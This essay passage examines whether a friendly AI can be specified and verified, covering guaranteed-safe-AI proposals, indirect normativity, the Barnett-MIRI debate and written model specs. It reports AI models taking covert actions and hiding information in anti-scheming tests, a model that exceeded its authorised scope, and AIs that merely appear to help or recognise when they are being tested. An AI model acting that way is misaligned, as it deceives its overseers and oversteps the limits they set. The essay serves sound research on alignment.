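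In the first, he is shopping for a refrigerator and wants the best one according to his own long-term values. To put this problem in NP, he would need a small program that could quickly confirm that a refrigerator was the best, perhaps with the help of some evidence, and he had no idea how to write one. He thought that even a perfect simulation of himself wouldn't help, because his long-term values differ both from what he says he values and from what his choices suggest. An AI could give him a proof that a certain refrigerator was the best, but the proof would have to assume something about his values, and he doesn't understand them well enough to judge whether the assumption is right.

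A commenter replied that Wentworth was using "problem" in two senses. Complexity theorists mean a precise mathematical question, such as how many choices of true and false satisfy a 3-SAT formula. Experts believe that even checking the count is hard, but anyone can describe a slow way to find it, which is to try every choice and count the ones that work. For the refrigerator, nobody can describe any method, however slow. If Wentworth could write a function that quickly scored each refrigerator correctly, the problem would be easy, because he could score them all and buy the one with the highest score.

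The commenter seems right, and the distinction makes the example more useful. Wentworth's difficulty is that he has no question to give the computer. Undecidability and slow computers don't cause it, so better algorithms won't remove it.

Writing down the wrong question is easy. A shopper might score refrigerators by litres of space per pound spent. A 300-litre model for £600 scores 0.5 and a 500-litre model for £800 scores 0.625, so the larger one wins, even if it doesn't fit in the kitchen and hums all night. The shopper would notice the size immediately and add a rule about it, but might take a week to notice the hum and might never connect it with sleeping badly. Wentworth described a similar problem with desks and chairs. He would get a sore neck after hours at a desk, and it took him some thought to work out that the screen was at a bad height.

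People buy refrigerators without a definition of the best one, and mostly they are happy enough. One of Wentworth's readers pointed out that it is easier to check that a chair is comfortable than to make one. Wentworth didn't deny that many properties are easy to check, but he claimed that people can't safely hand over the work of making AI safe if even one property is both necessary for their survival and hard to check. This is fair, but it doesn't show that such a property exists. The refrigerator example doesn't show this either, because a shopper who chooses badly can buy another one.

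In his second example, a contractor sends him a large piece of C code, and he wants to know whether it does what he intended and whether it has security holes. Verification tools are supposed to answer both questions, but he thought expressing what he wants in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code. He also expected a security expert to be suspicious of the tools' assumptions.

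The seL4 team's list of assumptions supports the second worry, but its figures support the first less well. The abstract specification took 4 of the roughly 30 person-months spent specifying, designing and writing the kernel, and it came to 4,900 lines, compared with 8,700 lines of C. The 4 person-months may slightly understate the effort of specification by leaving out thinking that the team did while designing the kernel. The team could also learn from earlier kernels of the same family. Nobody has ever made a friendly AI, so a customer who asks for one has less to go on.

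### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers nevertheless want to rely on written properties. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed in *Provably safe systems* that people run powerful AI only as programs that carry proofs of their own safety. Special hardware would check each proof and refuse to run a program without a valid one. The checker could be very simple, since 300 lines of Python are enough to check proofs in one well-known system. Tegmark and Omohundro expected neural networks to discover useful algorithms, but thought the programs people finally ran would mostly be ordinary code, because networks are too messy to verify.

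They divided the work into four steps:

1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge that the program needs.
2. Write the specification.
3. Write code that meets it.
4. Prove that the code meets it.

AI would do most of this, but people would keep control of the second step, with AI helping them check for anything they had forgotten. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro considered the last two steps the hard ones. AI systems have since become much better at finding proofs, so writing the specification is now a larger share of the difficulty.

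They also argued that proofs are necessary. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof exists that it is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. This is a good reason to prove whatever property people have written down, but an AI can equally find a harm that the property doesn't cover.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more general framework with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

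The world model is needed because people care about outcomes and not just outputs, which is why McCarthy distinguished performance specifications from input-output ones. The model will contain mistakes, but people can account for some of them. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, and a proof shows that the AI is safe for *n* steps if the model is right. The AI is then safe for those steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If *ε* is one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90 per cent for 1,000 steps and about 37 per cent for 10,000.

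This calculation doesn't cover mistakes in the specification. If the specification's definition of harm omits some kind of harm, the AI could cause that harm at every step and still meet the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, which helps if at least one of them includes what the others omit.

They rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 3, people write limited properties that are fairly easy to express. At level 6, people put a great deal of effort into writing comprehensive ones. At level 7, the specification covers everything people might want in every situation. "Good for humanity, on the whole" seems to belong near the top.

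They explain why the top is so hard to reach with the example of specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on countless facts about the world. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also sometimes disagree about whether anyone has been harmed at all.

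An obvious alternative is to measure something simpler that usually accompanies harm, such as how many users end up in hospital. But a chatbot optimised to lower this number might advise sick people to stay at home. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that such substitutes tend to fail once a system optimises for them. Partly for this reason, they want specifications that a system can satisfy completely. "At most one user in a million" has this form, whereas "as few users as possible" always gives the system a reason to do more. A limit reduces that incentive, but if it is strict enough, discouraging hospital visits may still be the easiest way to meet it.

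### What happened to the plan

Dalrymple directed the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in important industries, and so build support for a rule that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

The plan has changed a good deal. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled the part that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for this work, because general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

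Ammann, who now directs the programme, published a new plan in May 2026. She moved the £18 million that this had freed into tools for writing and checking proofs, and made cybersecurity the first application. She also wrote that countries had become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time. The plan describes a funder's intentions rather than results. It is also a different project, at least for now, because using AI to prove that a firewall works is much easier than proving that an AI is safe.

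Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs" and the assumptions around them. The programme therefore also funds ways to help people write and inspect specifications, such as showing them unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Similarly, attempts at proof exposed mistakes in seL4's specification. These methods should help most with mistakes that people recognise when they see an example, and less in cases like Wentworth's refrigerator, where he might not recognise the wrong one.

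### "Help", "terrorist" and "virus"

Tegmark and Omohundro describe a terrorist group that uses AI to design a deadly virus, has a laboratory make it, and spreads it with drones. With the infrastructure they propose, the design program, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so none of them would carry out its part of the attack.

A critic in an online discussion objected that the plan fails at the second step, writing the specification. Nobody knows how to define "virus" in terms of an AI's inputs and outputs without getting many unusual cases wrong. "Terrorist" is harder to define, and "help" is harder still.

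The critic then tried something simpler, a definition of "dog". A colour picture with 1,024 pixels on each side consists of about three million numbers. The definition would have to be a mathematical function that takes those numbers and gives the true probability that the picture contains what you would consider a dog. Nobody can write this function. People can train a neural network to recognise dogs and use the function it computes as the definition, but the network is then its own specification, and they would learn nothing by proving that it meets that specification.

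A defender of the plan replied that people will have to trust some neural networks in any case, and should choose carefully which ones. Many useful rules are easy to write, such as that a program must never read memory it has no right to read, or that a car must not crash into things. The defender believed that coarse rules like these would be enough to prevent the worst disasters, and that people could refine them later.

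Tegmark and Omohundro recommended starting with well-defined tasks. They consider it quite easy to write a formal specification requiring that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues add the example of DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A programmer can specify this without defining "virus" by listing forbidden sequences and requiring that the machine never produce them.

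These are improvements, and the objection doesn't count against them. But each rule covers only part of the danger it is meant to prevent. Someone who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, and the list of viruses doesn't include new ones, like the one the terrorists in the example were using AI to design. Coarse rules probably aren't enough to stop an intelligent opponent, who will look for whatever they don't cover, but they can still make an attack slower and more expensive.

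Dalrymple and colleagues suggest another way to avoid words that nobody can define, which is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of each part. An engineer can require that a self-driving car never come within a metre of a pedestrian, even though nobody can write down when its camera software has correctly recognised one, for much the same reason that nobody can define a dog. In the world model, a pedestrian is just an object with a position, so the rule is a simple inequality. Part of the difficulty remains, because somebody has to make sure that the pedestrians in the model correspond to the people in the street, but people can test that by comparing the model with what happens on the road.

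### Proving more in order to trust less

*Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, a blog post on formal verification, argues that people can have fewer specifications to get right when a system is larger.

A program depends on a compiler, which depends on a processor, and each needs a specification that the next one up can rely on. Suppose a program tries to read the 101st item in a list of 100. Its author may have assumed that this returns some harmless default value. The C language allows anything to happen after this error, so the compiler may produce code that does something else, and may even remove the program's own safety checks. If one team proves the program correct under the author's assumption and another proves the compiler correct under C's rule, both proofs are valid, but the system may still fail.

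The remedy is to prove everything together. Let *H* be a description of the hardware, *M* a specification of the programming language, and *T* the property that people want. One team proves that *H* implies *M*, and another proves that *M* implies *T*. If both use exactly the same *M*, it follows that *H* implies *T*. If *M* is too strong for *H* to imply, the first proof will fail, and if it is too weak to imply *T*, the second will. *M* doesn't appear in the result, so an auditor needs to read only *H* and *T*, and it doesn't matter whether *M* describes the language as its designers intended.

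This is a large saving, since the specification of a programming language can fill a book while *T* may fit on a page. The post's author worked on an internet-controlled lightbulb with a single proof covering all its digital parts, from the application down to the processor. A later project verified the software for a model garage door that only the holder of a private key can open or close. seL4 improved in the same way. The team extended the proof down to the binary code, so nobody had to trust the compiler any more. They also extended it up to integrity and confidentiality, so people who cared about those properties could rely on two fairly short statements instead of 4,900 lines.

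The post acknowledges that the top specification is still hard to get right, and for friendly AI the bottom one would be hard too. The lightbulb's proof could stop at the digital hardware, but whether an AI is good for humanity depends on how people respond to it, so *H* would have to describe people as well as processors. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable. They suggest instead proving that the system is safe for a range of things people might do, which would make *H* easier to believe but the proof harder to find.

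### Defining the goal by what people would conclude

Another approach is to refer to what people would decide was good if they could think about it properly, rather than describe what is good directly. Nick Bostrom called this *indirect normativity*. Mahoney's one-sentence definition of friendliness similarly referred to human brains.

Yudkowsky proposed the best-known version in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He began with someone who wants a diamond hidden in one of two boxes and picks box A, when the diamond is in box B. In one sense the person wanted box A, but in another they wanted box B, which they would have chosen if they had known more. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to act on the second kind of wanting, for humanity as a whole. Roughly, it should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further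 together, wherever their wishes would then agree.

With the boxes, anyone can check the answer by looking inside. To use the full definition as a test for an AI, people would have to do the following:

1. Find out what everyone alive wants and believes.
2. Work out how each person's wishes would change under the ideal conditions.
3. Determine where the resulting wishes agree.
4. Compare them with what the AI would do.

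The first step alone requires the information that Mahoney estimated at 10¹⁷ bits. The second needs a rule for the order in which people learn things, because "if they knew more" doesn't specify one. Someone who reads the arguments for a view first may reach a different opinion from someone who reads the arguments against it first. The third needs a rule about how much agreement is enough. If one person's dissent can block a wish, perhaps no wishes will remain, but majority rule might allow most people to mistreat the rest. So nobody can carry out the test, and until somebody supplies these rules, the definition may have more than one answer.

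In 2012 Paul Christiano tried to make an indirect definition mathematically precise. In outline, his construction has four steps:

1. Collect a large amount of data about one person's brain.
2. Use the simplest programs that fit the data to define a mathematical model of that person.
3. Imagine the model in an ideal environment, where it can think for as long as it likes and use an immensely powerful computer, and can bring in simulated advisers.
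4. Take whatever utility function it finally settles on as the AI's goal.

Once somebody has collected the data and filled in the details, these steps determine an answer, even if nobody ever calculates it. Similarly, "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π" refers to a definite digit, although no computer could reach it by working through the digits one by one. Christiano intended the AI to reason about the likely result instead of running the whole process, as a person can guess what a friend would say without asking.

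The construction also gives a possible answer to the commenter who said that nobody could describe any method of choosing a refrigerator. One method, though extremely slow, is to simulate Wentworth, give him as long as he needs to think about refrigerators, and buy the one he picks. Wentworth would presumably object that even then his choice might not match his long-term values. That mismatch would be a specification gap in an otherwise exact definition.

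The construction fails as a verifier at almost every step. Nobody has the data, and no program can always find the simplest explanation of arbitrary data, for reasons closely related to the halting problem. Even if a model fit the data, nobody could be sure that it would still behave like the person in conditions no real person has experienced. The deliberation in the third step is far too long to run. If someone handed over the finished utility function, people would still have to predict the AI's effects on the world to apply it.

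The AI's own estimate of the answer can't serve as the test, because a verifier is supposed to find out whether that AI is honestly trying to get the answer right. Christiano's proposal already relies on such an estimate, which may be reasonable if the AI is honestly trying.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow indirect definitions in their framework. They mention that a specification could define harm by how a group of wise people would hypothetically judge an outcome, provided that the world model can predict their judgment. Ammann similarly wants the specifications in her programme to be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". She proposes to work towards this partly by having actual groups of people deliberate about acceptable risks. These meetings would end, unlike Christiano's imaginary deliberation, but the participants would be no wiser or better informed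 than people normally are.

People can also know part of the answer without knowing all of it. They can be fairly confident, without completing Christiano's calculation, that the person in it would not choose a world in which everyone is dead, so a verifier could reject any AI that people catch planning one. But it couldn't accept an AI merely because nobody had caught it. To accept one safely, it needs a property that guarantees the AI is safe, and the properties that people can state tend to be very restrictive. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that has no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. Such an AI might well be safe, but it could do little of the good that people want from a friendly AI.

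## Does an AI that recognises good outcomes settle the matter?

Nobody has written down everything that makes one outcome better than another, but neural networks can still learn to make everyday moral judgements, much as they learn to recognise dogs. Language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, make judgements similar to people's in ordinary cases.

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a man whose mother is inside a burning building. He wishes for her to get further from the building's centre, and the machine that grants his wish throws her out. He also wanted her alive and unhurt, but he hadn't said so. Yudkowsky argued that a description of all the judgements a person would make about such outcomes would be finite, but not small. A modern chatbot told about the same fire will probably give sensible advice about bringing her out safely.

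### What Barnett claimed

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that researchers at MIRI should become somewhat more optimistic because of GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released that year. His argument depends on the difference between three achievements:

- An AI *understands* human values if it has an accurate idea of what people care about.
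- People have *specified* human values if they have a function they can consult, and it tells them how good any outcome is.
- An AI *cares* about human values if it acts to promote them.

An AI that understands human values doesn't automatically give people a function they can consult, because it might lie or say nothing. Even if people had such a function, the AI could still pursue something else.

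Barnett argued that MIRI had treated specification as a hard problem, separate from the problem of making an AI care about good outcomes. He pointed out that GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally does what users mean, even when their words could mean something else. He inferred that people would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good and get answers about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He concluded that specification, as one part of the alignment problem, had turned out to be easier than MIRI expected.

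He did not claim that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand human values, and he said so at the top of his post. He also did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, that anyone had completely solved specification, or that alignment as a whole is easy. In the discussion below the post, he listed several problems that would remain, including how to supervise systems more capable than people and how to stop their values from drifting.

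Barnett was in effect proposing a candidate for the judge that Melo and colleagues' filter needs.

### The genie that knows

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to predict what people approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping its preferences. He compared better predictions to better ball-bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine might contain ball-bearings if anyone could build it, but improving them shouldn't make people much more hopeful about building the machine.

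On his account, the complexity of human values still matters. If people have no reliable way to give an AI a chosen set of preferences, they are more likely to fail with a detailed set than with a simple one.

His colleague Rob Bensinger had made the case at length in a 2013 essay, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". Bensinger argued that a superintelligence could perfectly understand a request to be friendly and still have no goal that gives it a reason to comply. He was answering an argument, presented at the start of the essay, that friendly AI is easy because a superintelligence that doesn't understand the request is too stupid to be dangerous, and one that does understand it can easily do what people ask.

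One of his readers illustrated this with a program that plays tennis. The program uses Newton's laws to calculate where the ball will go, then moves a racket. If the programmer gets one instruction wrong, the program might move the racket out of the ball's way every time. Its physics would still be correct, and improving the physics would only make it avoid the ball more reliably.

The obvious remedy is to program the AI to find out what people really mean and then do that. Bensinger's objection has several steps:

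1. People would not write a superintelligence directly. They would write a *seed*, a simpler AI that improves itself until it becomes one.
2. The seed gets its goals from programmers who don't fully understand human values.
3. The AI uses its current goals to choose how to change itself, so it has no reason to replace them with what the programmers meant.
4. By the time it understands what they meant, this is just one more fact that it knows.
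5. The programmers could tell the seed to become friendly once it is clever enough to know what that means. But they would have to write this instruction in a form that the seed could follow, with criteria for recognising friendliness, and any mistake in those criteria would affect everything that came later.

Bensinger concluded that people can't ask a superintelligence what code to build it from, because it won't exist until they have written the code. If they found code that made an AI care about their true intentions, they would already have solved the problem. The critic in the thread about asking an AI to solve friendly AI had much the same point in mind.

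The argument works for the kind of AI it describes, but it makes two assumptions that fit today's systems less well. One is that the seed AI grows into a superintelligence without anyone correcting its goals along the way. Another reader asked whether an AI that only roughly cared about its users' intentions, and improved slowly, could help people design a better one. Bensinger thought such an AI might be either too weak to find the right answer or clever enough to be dangerous.

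Developers are now somewhere between having a test of the result and having instructions for building it. They train a model, study it, and use it to help build the next. The first model had to be built without this help, but later models can advise on how to build their successors. This helps only if the advice is good and honest, or if people can tell when it isn't.

The essay also assumes that programmers write the AI's goal as code. Barnett pointed out that Bensinger's genie cares a great deal about the goal it was given and ignores only what its makers meant by that goal. Restating his view a year later, he said that people around 2015 had often imagined an AI that followed a slightly wrong goal to the letter, and that language models typically don't behave like this. However, nobody can find a language model's goal by reading a line of code, so people lose one way of checking it.

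### Who was right about the past?

Both sides agree that MIRI expected a superintelligence to understand human values. They disagree about whether MIRI also thought that obtaining a function people could consult would be both hard and important.

The old texts give Barnett a good deal of support. In a 2016 paper, Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". A page on Arbital, a website that explained ideas about alignment, described the ideal solution as a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value, and said this would probably solve "the whole problem". Bensinger wrote in his own essay that rewarding a machine for becoming smarter is easy, but rewarding it for giving increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas is hard. Developers can now do the second by using a language model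 as the judge, at least up to roughly the standard of ordinary human judgement.

Other evidence favours MIRI. Soares writes in the abstract of his paper that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act as they intended. In the discussion, Bensinger said he didn't think MIRI had ever considered a function like Barnett's an important part of the problem.

They also disagreed about a talk in which Soares used a scene from *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI. Barnett took the scene as a warning about badly specified goals, and didn't expect AI systems in the near future to fail so dramatically at such tasks.

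Bensinger answered that the example was about how hard it is to write a formal goal that gets the job done without serious side effects, not about whether a machine would understand "fill the cauldron". Suppose the broom's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. A broom that is 99 per cent sure the cauldron is full has an expected utility of 0.99. If pouring in more water would make it 99.9 per cent sure, the broom should pour, because the goal includes no penalty for a wet floor.

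Barnett seems right that MIRI expected a usable function to be hard to obtain. It is less clear that GPT-4 provides the one MIRI had in mind. The function described on Arbital takes in the whole universe and returns its true value, whereas a chatbot takes in a few paragraphs and returns something like an average person's opinion. But MIRI's examples of the burning building and the cauldron require only ordinary judgement, so Barnett could reasonably read them as setting a lower standard than MIRI's theory did.

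The two sides' memories are easier to reconcile if the main surprise was how early machines learned to use language. In 2010 Yudkowsky approved of a commenter's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. If that were right, any machine that could judge a wish would be almost able to take over, and its judgement would come too late to be of much use. Bensinger accepts that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-4 does so early. Someone could have believed all along that a superintelligence would understand people and still have been surprised that a much weaker machine does.

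### What a human-level judge is worth

Bensinger also doubted that such a judge would help much. He wrote that a short program could dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good, but that nobody thinks this solves part of the alignment problem. People can already make ordinary moral judgements, so he questioned what an AI that can do the same would add.

An AI that recognises good outcomes can judge them faster than a person can. Training can require a very large number of verdicts, and a person spending one minute on each of a million cases would need about eight working years. A commenter added that a stranger on the telephone knows nothing about the decision and couldn't take in all the relevant details, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision. These are real advantages, but they make human judgement faster and more convenient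 without improving it.

Whether human judgement is good enough depends on what it has to judge. Another commenter thought that "pretty good" would stop being sufficient as AI systems became more powerful. Barnett asked whether a very moral and intelligent person who gained godlike powers would destroy the world despite the best intentions. The commenter answered "probably yes", but said that someone sufficiently moral and intelligent might not, and that it was unclear how moral and intelligent they would have to be. One worry was that someone can be a good neighbour without being a good judge or general, and that people have thought very little about how to be a good "god-emperor".

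Conitzer raises a related difficulty, which is that a superintelligent AI would probably have options that no human has thought of, and human concepts may fit them badly. Being human, he can't give a direct example, but a rough comparison is a judge in 1800 who has to decide whether copying a person's genome without permission is theft. The judge might be wise and honest, but people had not developed the concept of theft with such cases in mind. A language model that learned its concepts from human writing could have the same problem, and asking it a million times wouldn't help.

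Soares proposed a related test, in which developers would train a model only on text from before 1990 and ask it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect near-future models to come up with anything like the indirect definitions of human values that Yudkowsky and Christiano later proposed. He called the test only tangential, but it does distinguish a model that can think of good ideas about an unfamiliar problem from one that repeats them.

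Judging outcomes is also different from judging the AI that produces them, as checking that a list is sorted is different from verifying the algorithm that sorted it. Even if a model correctly approves a million outcomes, the AI that produced them may later produce bad ones. Barnett's function could judge outcomes very accurately and still be unable to verify that an AI is friendly.

### From judging to wanting

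Barnett's function would be more valuable if people could use it to give another AI the right goals. Bensinger thought that beliefs are easier to train than preferences, because reality "bites back" only against false beliefs. An AI that reasons badly about biochemistry will make wrong predictions in that field, and probably in economics and astrophysics too. An AI that doesn't care about people can still make good predictions in all three.

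A critic objected that if developers penalise an AI for hurting people just as they penalise it for getting facts wrong, it should learn to avoid both. Bensinger replied with the example of an AI that is supposed to make as much diamond as possible. Suppose it actually wants to calculate digits of π, but believes that making diamonds is the best way to do that, perhaps because its programmers want diamonds. It will do as well in training as an AI that wants diamonds, so training will not select for one over the other.

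The critic objected that an AI gets its wants from the behaviour that training reinforces, so developers can make those wants as sensitive to human morality as they like. Bensinger's example shows that an AI can behave well in training and still have the wrong goal, but not that this is likely.

Another commenter tried to make the question of likelihood more exact. Suppose training tends to find the simplest goal that produces good scores, and each extra bit in a goal's description halves its chances. If "help people" takes 60 bits to describe and "appear to help people" takes 50, the second is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. An AI that understands the world better can describe both goals more briefly, because it can refer to ideas it already has. But if this saves 30 bits on each, they take 30 and 20 bits, and the second is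 still about 1,000 times as likely. On this view, the relative likelihood depends on the difference between the two lengths, so showing that models understand human values doesn't by itself show that they are likely to adopt them.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* is more hopeful. It accepts that an AI can know what "honesty" means without wanting to be honest, but argues that today's models learn such concepts very early, which makes the concepts more likely to shape their motives. Our ancestors had no concept of a gene, so natural selection couldn't make them want to spread their genes as such, and they came to want food and sex instead.

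Experience so far is mildly encouraging. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, models that only learn to predict text have not become agents with goals of their own, even as they have grown much larger. Its author used to put the risk from this source at 5 to 10 per cent and now puts it at 1 to 5 per cent. The main problem of this type in practice has been misaligned personas, where a model takes on an undesirable character.

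The distinction between knowing and caring may also be too sharp for these systems. One of Barnett's critics in the discussion granted that current models do care about people's preferences, but said the real question was whether powerful ones would care *robustly*. They would need to have no conflicting goals, apply the right goals correctly in new situations, and keep doing so under much more pressure to get results. Whether a model cares robustly is a better question than whether it "really" cares, because people can test at least parts of it.

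### Written rules as a test and as an ingredient

Developers now also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's rules override those of a company that builds on the model, and the company's rules override a user's. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives more space to explaining reasons and contains only a few absolute prohibitions.

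Such a text becomes a test when a person or another model uses it to grade answers. Suppose the text includes an instruction not to flatter people, and a user asks for an opinion on a business that loses £2 on every sale. A grading model takes the text, the question and the answer as input and outputs whether the answer complies. It should pass an answer that points out the loss and fail one that only praises the user's ambition.

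Developers can also use the same text to train the model. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and revises it. Developers then train the model on the revised version. Next, the model writes pairs of answers, a grader chooses the one in each pair that fits the principles better, and further training makes answers like it more common. OpenAI has also trained models on the wording of its rules, so that they can recall the relevant ones and reason about them before they answer.

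Someone who had only the constitution could not build Claude, just as someone who had only a genome could not grow an animal. Building Claude also takes a model that already understands the text, a training method and a lot of computing power. A constitution is therefore mainly a loose definition, even if it looks like a blueprint. A grader turns it into a verifier, and a training method turns it into part of a recipe.

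Both uses work fairly well, but not perfectly. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how models should behave, taken from the developers' published rules. Software generated questions aimed at each statement, and models graded the answers. The main, modest requirement was that each developer's model should follow that developer's rules, as judged by the developer's own model. The study found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent across providers. Such a gap doesn't show whether the tested model broke the rules or the judge applied them wrongly.

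A grader can't give the right verdict when the written rules for a model's behaviour don't determine one. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, a 2025 preprint by Jifan Zhang, Henry Sleight and others, describes scenarios that force a model to choose between two legitimate values, such as respecting a user's wishes and protecting the user from harm. Twelve leading models disagreed significantly in more than 70,000 of these scenarios, and strong disagreement was often a sign that the rules contradicted each other or could be read in more than one way.

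Training on a text can change a model's behaviour a great deal. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a short set of principles that forbade covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. In tests unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The trained model was also more likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

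### When a model fails

In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October, but in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, which means roughly that it sometimes did things nobody had given it permission to do.

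The tests caught a bad candidate, as a verifier should, and OpenAI acted on the result. The property being tested was also much narrower than friendliness. Developers can usually check records to see whether an agent opened a file that was off limits, but there is usually no such record of whether the agent was good for humanity. If a model fails even the narrow test, its developer has good reason to withhold it without settling any of the harder questions.

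But developers can't learn how to build a model that would pass a test just from seeing one fail. Suppose a model oversteps its authority in 12 of 1,000 trial tasks. Its developers can read the records of those 12 and see what the model did wrong. The cause might be ambiguous instructions, earlier training that rewarded finishing a task by any means, or a goal that nobody intended, and each would need a different remedy. Teaching the model the limits of its authority would help only if it didn't already know them, and a model may still exceed limits it can state correctly.

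The developers could also use the 12 failures as training examples and run the test again. If no failures remained, the model might have learned to respect limits in general, or only to avoid those 12 mistakes.

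## Why passing the test may not make a system safe

Passing the test is weaker evidence of safety if developers tried an enormous number of candidates, or kept training one model on the cases it failed until it passed, because each mistake in the test then had many chances to let an unsafe system pass. If they tried only a few candidates, a small mistake in the test probably won't matter. The search may also do damage before it finds a system that passes. And a system that has behaved well in every case people tried may still behave badly in the next one.

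### One good design in a trillion

Suppose one possible AI design in 10¹² is good, and a test accepts every good design but also one bad design in 10⁶. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Despite the test's low error rate, someone who draws designs at random and keeps the first one that passes will almost certainly end up with a bad one.

In a hypothetical set of 10¹⁸ designs, about 10⁶ are good, and all of those pass the test. Nearly all the others are bad, but one in a million of the bad designs also passes, which is about 10¹² designs. So only about one in a million of the designs that pass is good.

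In symbols, let *p* be the share of designs that are good and *f* the share of bad designs that the test wrongly accepts. The chance that an accepted design is good is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For this to reach 99 per cent when *p* is 10⁻¹², *f* has to be about 10⁻¹⁴. People couldn't establish such a low rate by trying the test out, because even if it never made a mistake, they would need to run it on about 3 × 10¹⁴ bad designs to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 10⁻¹⁴.

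Using several tests helps a great deal if their mistakes are independent. Suppose one design in a trillion is good, and each test accepts every good design but also one bad design in a million. A design that passes two tests is then good about half the time, and one that passes three is good 99.9999 per cent of the time. But tests written by the same people probably share some gaps. If all three overlook the same kind of harm, a design that does that harm can pass them all.

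Even a verifier as sound as a proof checker can have an *f* well above zero, if *f* also counts designs that meet the written definition but aren't what people wanted.

One reply is that nobody builds AI by picking designs at random. Almost every possible arrangement of aluminium fails to fly, but an aeroplane that passes its flight tests is probably good, because engineers started with something that nearly worked. If one in 100 of the designs that builders produce is good, a design accepted by the test with one mistake in a million has a 99.99 per cent chance of being good. If only one in 10,000 is good, the chance is still 99 per cent.

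This is a good reply, and it means that the one-in-a-million result is not a forecast. But the reply assumes that *f* stays the same as the builders improve. It may not, because skilled builders' failures tend to look like successes, which makes them harder to catch than random junk. Suppose one design in 100 is good, but the test wrongly accepts one in ten of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 designs, 100 good ones and 990 bad ones pass, so only about 9 per cent of the accepted designs are good. If the builders also use the test to guide their work, they may produce more and more of the bad designs that it accepts.

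### The Outcome Pump

The wish-granting machine that threw a man's mother out of a burning building is an especially pure example of search. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) calls it the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If its owner specifies heads and flips a coin, the coin comes up heads, because the pump resets every future in which it comes up tails. The pump goes through futures until one passes the test, without thinking or wanting anything.

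The owner can also give outcomes different chances of a reset. If the pump resets 99 per cent of futures in which a coin lands heads and 1 per cent of those in which it lands tails, the odds of tails rise from 1:1 to 99:1. The man in the story couldn't give the pump instructions in English, so he held up a photograph of his mother and made a reset less likely the further she got from the centre of the building. The gas main exploded and flung her body high into the air.

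The pump had a safeguard called the Emergency Regret Button, and it automatically made any future in which the owner pressed this button extremely unlikely. Unlike a list of forbidden outcomes, this could guard against disasters that nobody had thought of. But the pump detected whether he pressed the button, not whether he regretted his wish, so the safeguard didn't rule out what happened, which was that a burning beam fell on him as he reached for the button.

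The son in Yudkowsky's story could have forbidden explosions, but then his mother might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. Yudkowsky argued that someone who keeps adding such exceptions will end up writing down their judgement of every possible course of events. He concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains an entire human morality. In a note added in 2024, he stressed that the story is about how much an AI would have to value, not what it could understand.

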